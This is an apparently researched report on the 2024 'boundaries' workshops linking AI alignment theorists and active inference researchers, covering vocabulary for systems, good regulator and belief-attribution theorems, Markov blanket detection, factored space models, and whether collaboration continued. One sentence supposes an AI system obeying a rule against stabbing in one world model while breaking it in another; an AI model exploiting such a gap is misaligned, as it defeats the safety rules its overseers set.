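Another small group spent Friday afternoon going through Virgo's talk slowly. In her post for the Topos Institute, Sophie Libkind says they wrote down all his key words and mathematical symbols to separate the ideas he cared about from incidental choices. Each person turned out to be silently translating the talk into a different kind of mathematics.

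Virgo had written, for example, $h\colon E\times A\to E\times A$. He was thinking of $E$ and $A$ as sets (presumably the states of the environment and the agent), of $E\times A$ as all pairs of one state from each, and of $h$ as an ordinary function. Another participant, David, was thinking of polynomial functors, which describe a system by the outputs it can show and, for each output, the inputs it can then receive. A third, Kevin, was thinking of fibrations, which attach to each space a collection of things defined over it. The usual choice for a talk like Virgo's is to attach the subsets of the space, so every state is either in the good set or not. Kevin had other choices in mind. One might be to attach a level of goodness to every state, so that 26 degrees is slightly bad and 60 degrees is terrible.

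These differences affect what even a simple sentence means. "The room stays in the good set" could mean that the next state is in the set, that every possible next state is, or that the next state is in the set with probability 99%. People who agree on the sentence could prove conflicting results about the same thermostat without noticing where their interpretations differed. Libkind thought these hidden disagreements about ontology, by which she means what the words refer to, made the group's conversations "fraught and halting".

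She doesn't object to such negotiations in general. She thinks people do this whenever they use mathematics to study something they care about, and she compares the experience to focusing, Eugene Gendlin's technique of attending to a vague feeling until one finds words that fit it. But at a workshop about boundaries, she had wanted to argue about the meaning of "boundary" and "boundary violation", and the group was instead arguing about "system" and "dynamics", which it had to settle first.

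### A vocabulary for a thermostat and a room

Libkind's group then proposed definitions based on David Jaz Myers's double categorical systems theory. Its central object is a double operad, which, roughly speaking, keeps track of the ways in which several things can combine into one and of how to compare them. Four of the words have definitions:

- An interface is a type of connection to the outside. A thermostat's interface has a temperature reading coming in and an on/off signal going out. A room's interface has the on/off signal and the weather coming in, and the temperature going out.
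- A system is an interface together with something that has that interface. A bimetallic strip, a microprocessor and a person watching a thermometer with one hand on the switch could all be systems with the thermostat's interface.
- An interaction is a wiring plan between interfaces. Here it connects the room's temperature to the thermostat's input and the thermostat's signal to the room's heater, and leaves the weather as an input to the whole. It doesn't specify which thermostat or which room.
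- A composite is what results from putting particular systems into the plan. A bimetallic thermostat and a certain bedroom become a heated bedroom, which is itself a system and can be part of a house.

Other terms are easy to define in this framework. A closed system is one whose interface has no inputs or outputs, such as the heated bedroom together with a model of the weather. Libkind also thinks "simulation" has an obvious meaning.

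The group had not yet defined four other ideas in Virgo's talk:

- State space. For the thermostat and room this would be all the combinations of temperature and heater setting. Libkind wanted it in order to describe ways of dividing up a system that don't match how it changes, such as the good set, which the room can leave.
- Forward-closed subspaces, such as the twelve states from which the room remains comfortable.
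- Time, which may be necessary for saying that something stays the same.
- Part of a system. Given only the heated bedroom, nothing in the vocabulary identifies the thermostat as one of its parts.

The definition of a good regulator depends on these ideas, so the vocabulary was enough to describe the thermostat and room but not yet to determine whether the thermostat was doing its job. The missing definition of a part matters most for boundaries. Thursday's group on wholes had been working on a similar problem, and Critch's formulas don't cover how to find an agent in a world that isn't already divided into parts.

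The vocabulary would also need an addition to express a boundary violation. Systems in it affect one another only through their interfaces, so nothing can bypass an interface. If a person's interface consists of their senses and actions, there is no way to describe a knife in the back. One could draw a second wiring plan with an extra connection straight to the person's organs and compare its predictions with the original's. This is close to the test Dalrymple had proposed for a breach, and a framework designed for comparing systems might be a good place to define that test.

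### Saturday, and Libkind's advice

The participants spent most of Saturday writing. A small group also discussed nondeterminism, and Kevin wrote up the results. On Sunday, the participants discussed a wide range of subjects.

Nondeterminism changes whether an agent counts as surviving. If a state can have several successors, a forward-closed set that contains the state has to contain all of them. In the five-state description of a glider, every shape can lead to "wrecked", so no set of healthy shapes is forward-closed and the glider never counts as regulating itself. It does count if one assumes an empty grid. For a person, the corresponding assumption would be a list of dangers that one may ignore, and the proof of their safety would hold only if those dangers could in fact be ignored. Virgo and his co-authors kept using possibilistic reasoning, most recently in *The Universal Property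 of Possibilistic Belief Updating* (Virgo, Capucci and colleagues, 2026), which deals with controllers that can't observe the full state of their environment.

Libkind concluded that a follow-up workshop could make meaningful progress only if the organisers fixed the meaning of the basic words beforehand. Participants could still revise those meanings if they had a proof that they had to, or "at least slightly more than just a vibe", and she expected the group to support such a change. She didn't insist on her own proposed framework, which she called "heretically synthetic" because it specifies how systems combine but not what they consist of. Organisers could instead choose polynomial functors, or a more concrete version of her framework in which every interaction is a wiring diagram.

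The advice is sensible for a four-day meeting. Virgo's talk was on Friday morning and Saturday was for writing, so only one afternoon was left for new mathematics, and one of the two groups spent it on vocabulary. Work in incompatible formalisms is also hard for others to combine later.

But fixing the definitions in advance would also have drawbacks, because the choice partly determines what the group can discover. Committing to ordinary functions would have excluded the gliders that might or might not survive. If the organisers had chosen double operads, the participants from artificial life might have spent Friday learning the language instead of arguing about it. The organisers would also need to know enough mathematics to tell which differences matter.

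Some evidence suggests that simpler mathematics would have been enough to start with. In their 2025 paper, Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem in a few pages by working with plain sets and functions, and referred readers to Myers's framework for other kinds of system. The drawback is that they write that extending the result to probabilities isn't obvious. As a reasonable compromise, organisers could have everyone start with one small example, such as the thermostat, and the simplest mathematics that can describe it. People who prefer a more general language could then show what it adds.

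Libkind's post also shows how easily the meaning of "boundary" shifts. When she explains why boundaries are useful, she lists the walls of her home, her nation's borders and her thermostat's set-point. The walls and borders separate an inside from an outside, but the set-point belongs to a viability regime. A group that had agreed on "system" and "dynamics" would still have had to decide which kind of boundary it was defining.

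### Moving away from Critch's formulation

After the workshop, Miyazono, Baltieri and Brendan Fong discussed how to continue. Miyazono was pleased that the meeting had started to produce concrete, solvable problems, but he worried that working on them could lead far from Critch's original four-part division of the world.

The diagram that Virgo and colleagues use is similar to Critch's. Their agent has an internal state, takes actions and receives sensor inputs from an environment, and these correspond fairly closely to Critch's four parts. Critch allows for leaks, but in their regulation setup the environment can affect the agent only through its sensors, so infiltration is zero by assumption. A theorem about such an agent may show that the agent can keep itself alive, but it can't account for a needle that bypasses the senses. AI safety researchers wanted a definition of boundaries largely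 to detect such intrusions.

Miyazono's worry therefore seems justified, though the theory could still include leaks. One could allow the environment a small direct influence on the agent's internal state and ask how large it can become before no regulating set remains. In the thermostat example, a fault might sometimes flip the heater's switch directly. If it can switch the heater on at 25 degrees, the room will reach 26, and the twelve safe states are no longer safe. Finding the limit on such influence would connect Critch's measure to survival. The measure doesn't do this by itself, because it counts every bit of infiltration equally, however much harm the bit does.

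Miyazono also suggested a problem closer to Dalrymple's needs. Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, as Miyazono describes it, might build something like a collection of scientific theories that people can combine. Miyazono wanted a way to specify a boundary violation in one model and confidently identify the same violation in another. A stabbing, for example, is a blade displacing tissue in a mechanical model and a loss of blood pressure in a physiological one. If these aren't identified as the same event, an AI system could obey a rule against stabbing in one model and break it in the other. Libkind's vocabulary could be useful because it describes how systems combine and simulate one another, but it doesn't yet include a definition of a violation to translate.

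## Which papers and write-ups followed, and which were joint work?

While the April workshop was still running, Thomas Kwa asked Lakin, "Any technical results yet?" It was a fair question, since the Austin meeting had ended two months earlier. The Berkeley participants started at least four texts in their writing sessions:

- Sophie Libkind's post on vocabulary.
- At least two write-ups by Martin Biehl. The second came out of Friday's attempt to generalise the law of requisite variety.
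- Kevin's post on nondeterminism, which came out of Saturday's small group.

Miyazono shared these texts before reading them and warned people not to expect him to answer questions about them, so listing them was not an endorsement of their results. Libkind's post for the Topos Institute contains definitions but no theorem. She regards even the agreement to fix definitions as a boundary, because it separates what participants may renegotiate from what they may not. She would also rather discuss the subject in terms of containers and integrity, which would have changed the terminology again before anyone had settled the definition.

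*Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety* collects what Lakin, writing as Chipmonk, considers his twelve best posts on the subject. He co-wrote three of them: the dialogue with Dalrymple, the Berkeley retrospective with Miyazono, and the earlier post on terminology. None has an active inference researcher as a co-author. Lakin wrote the newest post, on why autonomy requires boundaries, by himself.

Four papers that appeared between December 2024 and August 2025 contain much more mathematics. Each has at least one author who attended a workshop, and each bears on a problem discussed at the workshops.

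### Attributing beliefs to a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and the mathematician Matteo Capucci wrote two of the papers together. The earlier one concerns the internal model principle, which is related to the good regulator theorem in control theory. According to this principle, a controller that cancels out a recurring disturbance can do so, under suitable assumptions, because it contains a model of the disturbance's cause. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) asked whether "model" here means the same as it does in cognitive science, where researchers often describe the brain as performing Bayesian inference.

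Suppose that a greenhouse stands in a climate where every day is the same, and a 24-hour timer runs its heater. A thermometer corrects the timer whenever the greenhouse strays from the right temperature. Once the timer is right, it needs no more corrections. The week outside has 168 hours and the timer has only 24 settings, but they stay in step, because each moves forward by one every hour. Baltieri and colleagues call the timer a model of the week because there is a map $\mu$ from the detailed states onto the simpler ones that agrees with how both change:

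$$\mu(\mathrm{upd}_{\text{week}}(x))=\mathrm{upd}_{\text{timer}}(\mu(x)).$$

Here $\mathrm{upd}$ takes each state to the next. One can also read the map backwards. When the timer is at 6 a.m., the time outside could be 6 a.m. on any of seven days, so an observer can treat the timer as believing that it is 6 a.m. on an unknown day. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model of this kind has such an interpretation. The beliefs change as they would in Bayesian filtering, a method for tracking a hidden state that changes over time, but they are sets of possibilities rather than probabilities. As far as the researchers know, nobody had formally connected the two notions of model before.

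The connection covers only a narrow class of controllers. The timer's beliefs never depend on anything it observes, and no hour is possible under more than one setting. Both are true of every controller the proof covers, because the internal model principle assumes that a controller stops reacting to the system it regulates once it reaches its target. The thermostat from the April discussion doesn't meet this condition, because it has to keep reading the temperature to know when to switch. A controller that has to stay within a margin of error despite noise doesn't meet it either.

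The usual version of the principle also assumes that, once regulation succeeds, the state of the environment determines the state of everything else. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, including itself. That version is closer to the concerns of embedded agency.

Virgo and colleagues dropped the restrictive assumptions in their later paper and proved a good regulator theorem that does cover the thermostat. Let $R$ be the twelve combinations of temperature and heater setting from which the room in the April example always stays comfortable, and let $x$ be the heater setting and $y$ the temperature. An observer can then attribute to the thermostat the belief

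$$\psi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in R\}.$$

When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 to 24 degrees. When the heater is off, it "believes" that the room is at 20 to 25.

The attribution counts as consistent only if these beliefs never rule out anything that a careful person with the same information would still consider possible. Someone who knows that the heater is on and the room is at 19 to 24 degrees expects it to be at 20 to 25 a minute later. If the thermometer then reads 24, they know the temperature exactly. The thermostat switches the heater off, and its belief is now only that the room is somewhere from 20 to 25. It has forgotten most of what it learned, but the definition allows this because 24 is still in the range.

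Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator of its environment if and only if it always satisfies its goal according to the beliefs an observer can attribute to it in this way. The condition is $\psi(x)\subseteq\phi(x)$ for every $x$, where $\phi(x)$ is the set of environment states that are acceptable when the agent is in state $x$, and the agent's beliefs must be non-empty in at least one state. The proof is short because $R$ and $\psi$ contain the same information. $R$ is a list of pairs, and $\psi$ groups them by the agent's state.

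The theorem applies to every good regulator partly because it requires so little of a model. One of the paper's examples is a doorstop, which has only one state and works just by being in place. It has a model in this sense, but its beliefs never change. At the other extreme is a detective, who solves the case by changing beliefs about the suspects as evidence comes in. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that there is no point in designing a regulator without first building a model, since a doorstop can be made without modelling the door.

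The beliefs also depend on the observer. Left alone, the thermostat settles into a cycle in which the heater is on from 20 to 23 degrees and off from 24 down to 21. These eight states also never lead outside the acceptable range, so an observer could use them as $R$. "On" would then mean a belief that the room is at 20 to 23 degrees, although nothing about the thermostat or the room has changed. According to the paper, the choice still isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. The theorem guarantees that an interpretation exists, which is much weaker than what an alignment theorist might hope for, a proof that every capable AI system contains a world model one could find and inspect.

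For boundaries, the main gap is that the definition doesn't constrain an agent's beliefs after an event that its model rules out, and boundary violations will often be such events. Suppose the heater is off and someone holds a match to the thermometer, which then reads 40 degrees. No temperature that the thermostat's model allows could have produced this reading, so the definition allows the thermostat to have any beliefs afterward.

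The authors suggest ways to reduce the observer's role. One is to use category theory to study every possible division into agent and environment, along with every possible goal. Another is to give biological reasons for preferring some goals, perhaps by counting a state as good whenever the system still exists in it. The second approach resembles Critch's requirement that a living system make decisions that preserve its own boundary, but both still need a mathematical account of what it means for the system to exist.

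### Finding a boundary that moves

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) addresses how to locate a boundary that nobody has drawn in advance. Beck and Ramstead work within the free-energy principle but concede that the definition of a Markov blanket is too broad to pick out objects, since every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. Much of the earlier literature therefore also required an object and its blanket to keep consisting of the same elements. Beck and Ramstead think this rule is too strict, because it excludes a flame travelling down a fuse, where the burning material keeps changing, and too loose, because it counts any arbitrary stretch of the fuse as an object.

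They treat the flame's boundary as the single point $y_b(t)$ between the burned and unburned parts of the fuse, and require only that the temperature $T$ there equal the ignition temperature. Combined with the usual equation for heat that spreads along a rod and escapes into the air, this gives

$$\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial t}-\frac{\partial^2}{\partial y^2}+h\right)T=\sigma_p^2\,\lambda(t)\,\delta\big(y-y_b(t)\big).$$

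The left side describes the spreading and cooling, with $h$ as the rate of cooling. The right side is zero everywhere except at the boundary, so the flame is mathematically a moving heat source. Its strength is proportional to $\lambda(t)$, the energy needed to keep the flame moving at a given speed. $\sigma_p^2$ measures how far the temperature may depart from the ordinary heat equation. The boundary stays well defined even though no piece of matter remains in it.

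In this example, someone has already specified where the flame is. To find objects without that help, Beck and Ramstead add a version of Occam's razor, which favours divisions of the world that make its overall behaviour simple to describe. Their algorithm starts with measurements of many small elements over time and assumes that a few hidden variables drive them. Each variable describes the environment, an object's boundary or an object's inside. The environment and the inside can affect each other only through the boundary.

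Every element also has a label that places it in the environment, a boundary or an inside. The labels can change, but an element must become part of the boundary before it can move from the inside to the environment. The algorithm fits the model to the data by variational Bayesian expectation maximisation, which broadly means that it estimates the labels and hidden variables, improves the rules for how they change, and repeats. It doesn't try every possible blanket, which would be impractical in a large system. Finding blankets is NP-hard even when nothing moves, so no known efficient method always works.

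Beck and Ramstead report that the algorithm correctly labelled the components of four simple systems: Newton's cradle (a row of hanging steel balls that pass on a collision), a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a well-known example of chaos. People can easily check the labels for the first three against their own idea of the object. The correct labels for the Lorenz attractor are less obvious, because it comes from three equations and has no body or surface. These demonstrations are useful, but finding the people in a city would be much harder.

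The approach answers much of the grasshopper objection. If the elements are small regions of space, their labels can change as the grasshopper hops, so the blanket moves with it. But the measurements would have to be frequent, because a region that went from the middle of the grasshopper to empty air between measurements would make a jump that the rules forbid. Critch's definition has a similar problem when its time steps are too long.

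Occam's razor may also help exclude the cube of empty air that has a perfect boundary under Critch's formulas, since treating the cube as a separate object wouldn't make the world simpler to describe. But the algorithm picks out flames and steel balls as well as cells, so people would still have to choose which objects deserve protection.

The algorithm also doesn't measure breaches. In its model, the environment never affects an object's inside directly, so a stabbing would either reduce the model's accuracy or make the blade part of the victim's boundary. Adding Dalrymple's comparison of two models might allow the algorithm to measure breaches.

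Beck and Ramstead's definition of object types raises a further difficulty. Two objects have the same type if their boundaries behave the same way over time, whatever is inside. This works well for describing machines, and it matches how engineers and reinforcement learning researchers decide when two systems are equivalent. But a safety rule that protected only a person's type would allow someone to replace the person's brain with a device that produced the same behaviour.

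### Order without a clock

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, don't assume a clock but define a kind of time from something more basic. They start with a finite set of independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treat every other variable as a function of them. The history of a variable $X$, written $\mathcal H(X)$, is the smallest set of factors that determines it. $X$ comes before $Y$ if

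$$\mathcal H(X)\subseteq\mathcal H(Y),$$

and strictly before it if $\mathcal H(Y)$ also contains something more.

In Ben's house sale, the earlier example of logical time, let factor $a$ be whatever leads the AI system to choose its offer, $b$ the way Ben reacts to offers, and $c$ his sister's opinion. The offer has history $\{a\}$ and Ben's decision has history $\{a,b\}$, so the offer comes first. The sister's letter has history $\{c\}$ and no order relative to either. The definition also reflects the influence of a simulation. If the AI system tests its drafts on a simulation of Ben, the offer depends on how Ben reacts, so its history becomes $\{a,b\}$. His decision has the same history, so neither comes strictly before the other.

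The framework is mainly meant to handle variables that are exact functions of other variables, such as the temperature of a gas, which depends on the energies of its particles. Suppose a slightly unreliable thermometer measures the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the particles' energies add no information about the reading, and once every particle's energy is known, the temperature adds none. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no causal graph of these variables can represent both facts while also showing that the reading depends on the gas.

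This is relevant to the dispute about whether Markov blankets can follow moving agents. In a factored space, even the temperature of the grasshopper's surface has a history like any other variable, so one can ask what comes before it and what it depends on. That answers at least part of Demski's worry about the causal role of such variables.

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. The conditional version defines the histories after fixing the value of a third variable. The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent, given a third, exactly when they are statistically independent given that variable under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. This extends a standard result about causal graphs to variables that are exact functions of others.

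The words "every probability distribution" exclude independence that holds only for particular probabilities. When two fair coins land independently, the result of the first is also independent of whether the two match, but only because the second coin is exactly fair. If the second coin landed heads 51% of the time, a match would be slightly more likely when the first landed heads. (Garrabrant and colleagues put the bias on the first coin, which wouldn't create any dependence.) The two coin results are independent of each other whatever their biases, so their independence is structural.

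The same property could fix a weakness in Critch's measure, which misses the influence of an environment that never varies. If a factored space model lists another value of the environment as possible, however unlikely, then an inside that copies the environment depends on the environment's factor, so the two are not structurally independent. But structural independence either holds or fails, with no degrees in between. The gravity of a passing lorry affects every atom in a person's body, so it would break independence just as a knife would. A practical definition might use factored spaces to determine which influences exist and something like Critch's measure to determine their size.

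Someone also has to choose the factors. Every probability distribution has a trivial model with only one factor, in which everything that varies has the same history, so nothing is separate from anything else. Garrabrant's framework can express a boundary more flexibly than a causal graph, but like the other approaches, it depends on how people model the world.

### Who influenced whom?

An attendee's name on a paper is weak evidence that the workshop contributed to it. An acknowledgement of the workshop, or a collaboration that began there, would be much stronger evidence. To count as joint work between the two groups, a paper also needs both an alignment theorist and an active inference researcher among its authors, and none of the four papers has both.

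| Paper | Authors who attended | Thanks a workshop? | Earlier basis for the work | Joins the two groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Garrabrant (Austin) | Not established | Garrabrant's finite factored sets | No |
| Beck and Ramstead | Beck (Austin) | No | Research on the free-energy principle | No |
| Baltieri and colleagues | Baltieri (both), Virgo and Biehl (Berkeley) | No | Work by Virgo and Biehl from 2021 and 2023 | No |
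| Virgo and colleagues | Baltieri (both), Virgo and Biehl (Berkeley) | No | Work by Virgo and Biehl from 2021 and 2023 | No |

Factored space models reframe finite factored sets, which Garrabrant published in 2021. Four of the paper's six authors list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, as an affiliation, and Garrabrant is the only one on Lakin's published list of Austin attendees. The Austin discussions may have affected how he presented the ideas, but the framework predates them.

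Beck and Ramstead both list Noumenal Labs as an affiliation, which is a simpler explanation for their collaboration than a workshop that only Beck attended. They thank only Karl Friston. Their paper is the one most closely connected to what the alignment theorists had asked for, since a safety rule based on measured boundaries needs an algorithm to detect them. But active inference researchers had their own reasons to want such an algorithm, and Beck and Ramstead present theirs as a missing piece of their field's theory.

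The evidence that the Berkeley workshop had some influence is strongest for the two 2025 papers by Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci, since the later one is about the subject of Virgo's talk there. In earlier work they interpreted physical systems as holding probabilistic beliefs, but both 2025 papers use sets of possibilities instead. One group at the workshop spent Thursday on possibilistic descriptions of gliders, so the workshop might have encouraged the change.

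There are also good reasons to doubt the connection to the workshop. Possibilistic reasoning has a long history in control theory and computer science, and the published accounts don't list who was in the glider group. Forward-closed sets, which are central to the 2025 theorem, were already part of Virgo's talk, so he probably had the idea before he came to Berkeley. Virgo and colleagues say their work arose partly from an effort to remove approximations and technical assumptions from Friston's 2019 account of the free-energy principle. They thank Simon McGregor and Inman Harvey for discussions and don't mention the workshop. Virgo, Biehl and Baltieri all had affiliations in Japan, so they could have worked together without it.

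The nearest thing to a link with alignment research is Capucci's funding from ARIA, where Dalrymple runs Safeguarded AI. Both papers acknowledge the funding but don't name the programme it came from, and Capucci isn't known to have attended either workshop. The money could have come through Dalrymple's interest in the mathematics of systems and had nothing to do with the workshops.

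## Did alignment theorists and active inference researchers keep working together?

There is little sign that they did. Several participants stayed in contact after April 2024, and some started new projects together, but nearly all of them came from category theory, active inference or biology. The alignment theorists from Austin hardly appear in accounts of the later meetings.

Alignment theorists and active inference researchers do not seem to have written a joint paper. Outsiders can also look for weaker evidence of collaboration, such as later meetings between the two groups, a funder that paid for work by both, or an organisation that people from both joined.

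### Meetings after Berkeley

The most direct attempt to keep the groups in contact was Lakin's grant for Baltieri to attend the alignment conference ILIAD. Baltieri had already attended both workshops, so the grant maintained an existing link.

Virgo and Biehl joined a panel at a workshop in Kyoto, where the discussion returned to some of the issues from Berkeley. Miyazono, who mentions the panel, doesn't name the workshop or any alignment theorist who took part. Virgo and Biehl were already collaborators, so the panel is mainly evidence that they were still thinking about the subject.

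Sophie Libkind and David Spivak organised ACT2Infer at the Topos Institute from 18 to 20 September 2024, five months after the April workshop. According to the Topos Institute's *ACT2Infer*, the aim was to begin stating the principles of active inference in the language of category theory. The ten participants included Adam Goldstein and Alex Zhu, who had both been in Austin, and Libkind, who had been at the Berkeley workshop. Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch and for a few days the interim head of OpenAI, paid for it.

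None of the five alignment theorists from Austin is on the participant list. Topos describes the participants as experts in active inference, applied category theory or both, and the stated aim mentions neither safety nor boundaries, so an alignment theorist would have had no obvious role. The closest to one is Shear, who was an independent researcher in alignment and agency before he founded a company, according to Softmax's *Who we are*, but Topos lists him only as the funder.

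According to the same page, Goldstein co-founded the travel search company Hipmunk and later joined Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University to study cell signalling, bioelectricity and basal cognition (roughly, problem-solving by cells and other simple living things). He also took part in a recorded conversation, Thoughtforms Life's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, which covers free energy, sorting algorithms and whether to explain behaviour by mechanisms or by goals. At least one Austin participant has therefore discussed active inference with Friston, though possibly before the workshop.

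ACT2Infer also followed Libkind's advice from April to choose a mathematical language in advance, and the participants knew they would be using category theory. A month later, Libkind (2024) announced in *Two takeaways from ACT2Infer* a talk whose main conceptual point was a polynomial functor account of active inference.

The attraction of polynomial functors is easy to illustrate. Suppose that someone can open their eyes and see one of 1,000 images, or close them and see only darkness. The polynomial for this interface is

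$$y^{1000}+y.$$

Each term represents something the person can do, and its exponent is the number of things they might then sense. Active inference needs a description like this because an agent acts partly to control what it will sense next. It might also be useful for describing boundaries. In Critch's formulas, closing one's eyes changes the probabilities of different perceptions but not the list of possible perceptions. The polynomial shows directly that the person has closed a channel.

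Each participant ended ACT2Infer with a five-minute talk, and Topos put several of the recordings online. A short talk is less useful to other researchers than a paper, but it is realistic to ask everyone for one after two and a half days. The April participants had most of a day for writing and started only a handful of texts.

Topos also stayed in contact with the artificial life researchers. The programme of its online seminar, the *Topos Colloquium*, lists a talk by Virgo on 4 September 2025, "Towards a mathematical theory of intentional systems". His co-author Matteo Capucci had spoken in March 2025. Chris Fields, who has written on the free-energy principle with Friston and Levin, spoke on 19 September 2024, the second day of ACT2Infer. None of the alignment theorists from Austin is listed as a speaker from the seminar's start in 2021 to May 2026. Their absence isn't surprising, since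 most of the talks are about category theory, and a single seminar talk is only weak evidence of collaboration. But Topos is the one institution where people from the April workshop clearly kept meeting, and the alignment theorists weren't part of those meetings.

### Did Softmax take up the idea of boundaries?

Shear, Goldstein and David Bloomin, an infrastructure engineer, founded Softmax, an AI alignment company that had announced its plans by spring 2025. It is the closest these contacts came to producing an organisation. One founder had been in Austin, and another had funded ACT2Infer.

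Softmax calls its approach "organic alignment" and claims that the kinds of agents that stay aligned with humans are the kinds that stay aligned with one another. *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a sympathetic description of the company, explains that Softmax trains small virtual agents by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, where they tend to settle into stable roles, much as cells in an embryo become skin or muscle. Softmax hopes that agents that depend on each other will come to share the goal of making the whole group flourish. The post gives no figures for these experiments, so it is hard to judge how stable the roles are.

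Softmax's *research that inspires us* overlaps with the workshops' subject. It has a section on how parts form functional wholes, and one of the April groups had tried to specify things by the wholes they belong to. In *Scaling alignment*, Softmax says it is pursuing a mathematical theory, arguing by analogy that people can put up impressive buildings by intuition but need structural physics to build a skyscraper.

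Organic alignment nearly reverses Dalrymple's emphasis. A boundary rule would require an AI system not to interfere with what is inside people's boundaries, whether or not it shares their goals, while organic alignment is supposed to make the goals shared. Cells show why someone might want both. They cooperate extraordinarily well, but a healthy body also kills huge numbers of them when the whole is better off without them. A person who joined a group with AI systems would want some protection against being treated like a cell, and a shared goal of group flourishing doesn't obviously provide it. Boundary protocols could provide that protection if someone worked them out.

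Softmax doesn't seem to be continuing the collaboration. None of the titles in Softmax's *Essays and research*, a list that runs to October 2026, mentions boundaries or membranes. Goldstein is now a board member and "Founder Emeritus", and no other Austin participant is on the company's team page. The team includes specialists in reinforcement learning, cognitive architectures and infrastructure, but nobody whose biography mentions active inference.

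Softmax, which an Austin participant co-founded, may also have funded Lakin, the workshops' main organiser. Lakin probably wrote *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a post that discloses research funding from Softmax. The post doesn't specify what the research was about, and it never mentions boundaries. It argues that developers should start from the alignment they want and grow intelligence in its service, instead of training a capable system and then trying to steer it.

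### What became of the boundaries project

No third workshop seems to have taken place under the boundaries name by October 2026, although Lakin (2023) had mentioned in his funding request exploring other workshops with a large related research group, which he did not name.

Lakin's newsletter appears to have stopped after one issue, which he sent during the April workshop. There was at least some interest in it. A reader called Eli replied to ask what came out of the meeting and looked forward to "being involved in this space".

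After the April meeting, Miyazono wrote that he was exploring ways to fund work on the open problems and invited interested people to email him at Atlas Computing. He doesn't appear to have announced any funding since. Boundaries were only one part of Atlas Computing's work on Dalrymple's architecture, so the organisation could do well without returning to them.

Scott Alexander spent about $3 million on two rounds of grants, including Lakin's $40,000 boundaries grant. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that when he liked an idea but worried it would reach an interesting intermediate result and then stagnate, the worry was correct in almost every case. This pattern fits the history of the workshops fairly well, though Alexander doesn't apply it to the boundaries grant and allows that such projects may do good in ways that are hard to measure. He was also more ambivalent about his science grants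 than about any others, because published research is hard to evaluate from outside. The workshops are an example of this difficulty, since they met as promised and produced written work, but it is still unclear how much changed as a result.

ARIA had much more money than any of the workshops' known backers. Dalrymple's four-year Safeguarded AI programme there was due to run until about 2028, and another meeting like the one in Berkeley would have cost about a thousandth of the programme's budget. None of the organisers reports that ARIA paid for another meeting or for further work on boundaries. The closest known link is Capucci's ARIA funding, which may not have come from this programme.

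Dalrymple's programme needed mathematics for world models and specifications of many kinds, and a researcher could contribute to it without using the word "boundary", so it doesn't follow that he lost interest. Participants may also have preferred a grant to do the mathematics to another week of discussing what to work on. But funding separate teams doesn't by itself get alignment theorists and active inference researchers to talk to each other.

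### Two earlier meetings at Topos

Alignment researchers and category theorists had met before under better conditions. In May 2021 the Topos Institute held an online summit called Finding the Right Abstractions, which grew out of exchanges with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Critch, Garrabrant and Spivak organised it. The Long-Term Future Fund funded it and later helped pay for the Austin workshop. The participants met for three hours on two mornings a week for three weeks. They heard fourteen lectures, split about evenly between the two fields, and each lecture had a shared document where everyone could write questions and ideas.

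Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist who attended as the official recorder, wrote in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that alignment researchers and category theorists often talked past each other. An alignment researcher would propose a way to tackle a problem, and a category theorist would question the concept it relied on. When someone wanted to control AI to reduce existential risk, for instance, a category theorist would ask whether a thermostat controls the room or the room controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but admitted that this must be frustrating for people with an urgent problem. In most of the conversations he heard, the category theorists didn't then offer tools for solving it.

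Hirsh thought they could have. His examples are paradoxes that mathematicians escaped by replacing a universal assumption with extra structure. If every description defines a set, then there is a set of all sets that don't contain themselves, and it leads to a contradiction whether or not it contains itself. Set theorists avoided this by specifying which ways of building sets are allowed. Hirsh suggested treating "control" or "truth" similarly, by asking what structure a situation needs before the word makes sense. Virgo and colleagues' 2025 paper does something like this for the thermostat question, by requiring an observer to state a goal and draw a line between agent and environment before calling anything a regulator.

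Two ideas from the summit are directly relevant to boundaries. In her lecture, Libkind distinguished machines, which affect each other through connections from outputs to inputs, from resource sharers, which affect each other by changing something they share, as two farms do when they pump from the same well. She conjectured that a "thing" is a changing system that interacts with other things mostly as a machine. This is close to a definition of an agent boundary, and it may answer Garrabrant's later objection that some features of a boundary, such as skin temperature, depend on both sides. In Libkind's terms, those features would be shared resources, and an agent could have some of them as long as most of its interactions were machine-like.

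The other came from a conversation about Kelly betting, a strategy that maximises the expected logarithm of one's wealth. Hirsh overheard someone say that if agents pursue the logarithm of what they can trade, "the boundaries between the agents don't matter so much". The speaker probably meant that several Kelly bettors can together place the same bets as a single bettor with all their money. When a bookmaker takes no cut, a Kelly bettor splits all their money between the outcomes in proportion to how likely they think each one is. Someone with $60 who thinks rain is 80% likely bets $48 on rain and $12 against it. Someone with $40 who thinks rain is 30% likely bets $12 on it and $28 against. Their combined bets are $60 on rain and $40 against, the same as those of one bettor with $100 who thinks rain is 60% likely. A bookmaker who saw only the totals couldn't tell whether there were two agents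 or one. This approach involves looking for goals that would be the same wherever the boundaries were, while participants in the 2024 workshops looked for ways to locate the boundaries.

Hirsh proposed a follow-up, "Testing the Right Abstractions", where people from both fields would apply the ideas to see if they worked. Topos held another meeting around the beginning of 2023, under a longer version of the old name, Finding the Right Abstractions for Healthy Systems. The 24 researchers who attended came mainly from applied category theory and AI safety. Di Lavore and Román (2023), who both took part, give much of the credit for the workshop's success to its moderator, Duncan Sabien, who had also moderated the 2021 summit, and to a company that handled the venue, food and schedule. Everyone met daily to decide which research directions to pursue. Their post, *What made the FRA workshop structure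 successful?*, doesn't report what the research found or how many participants had been at the summit.

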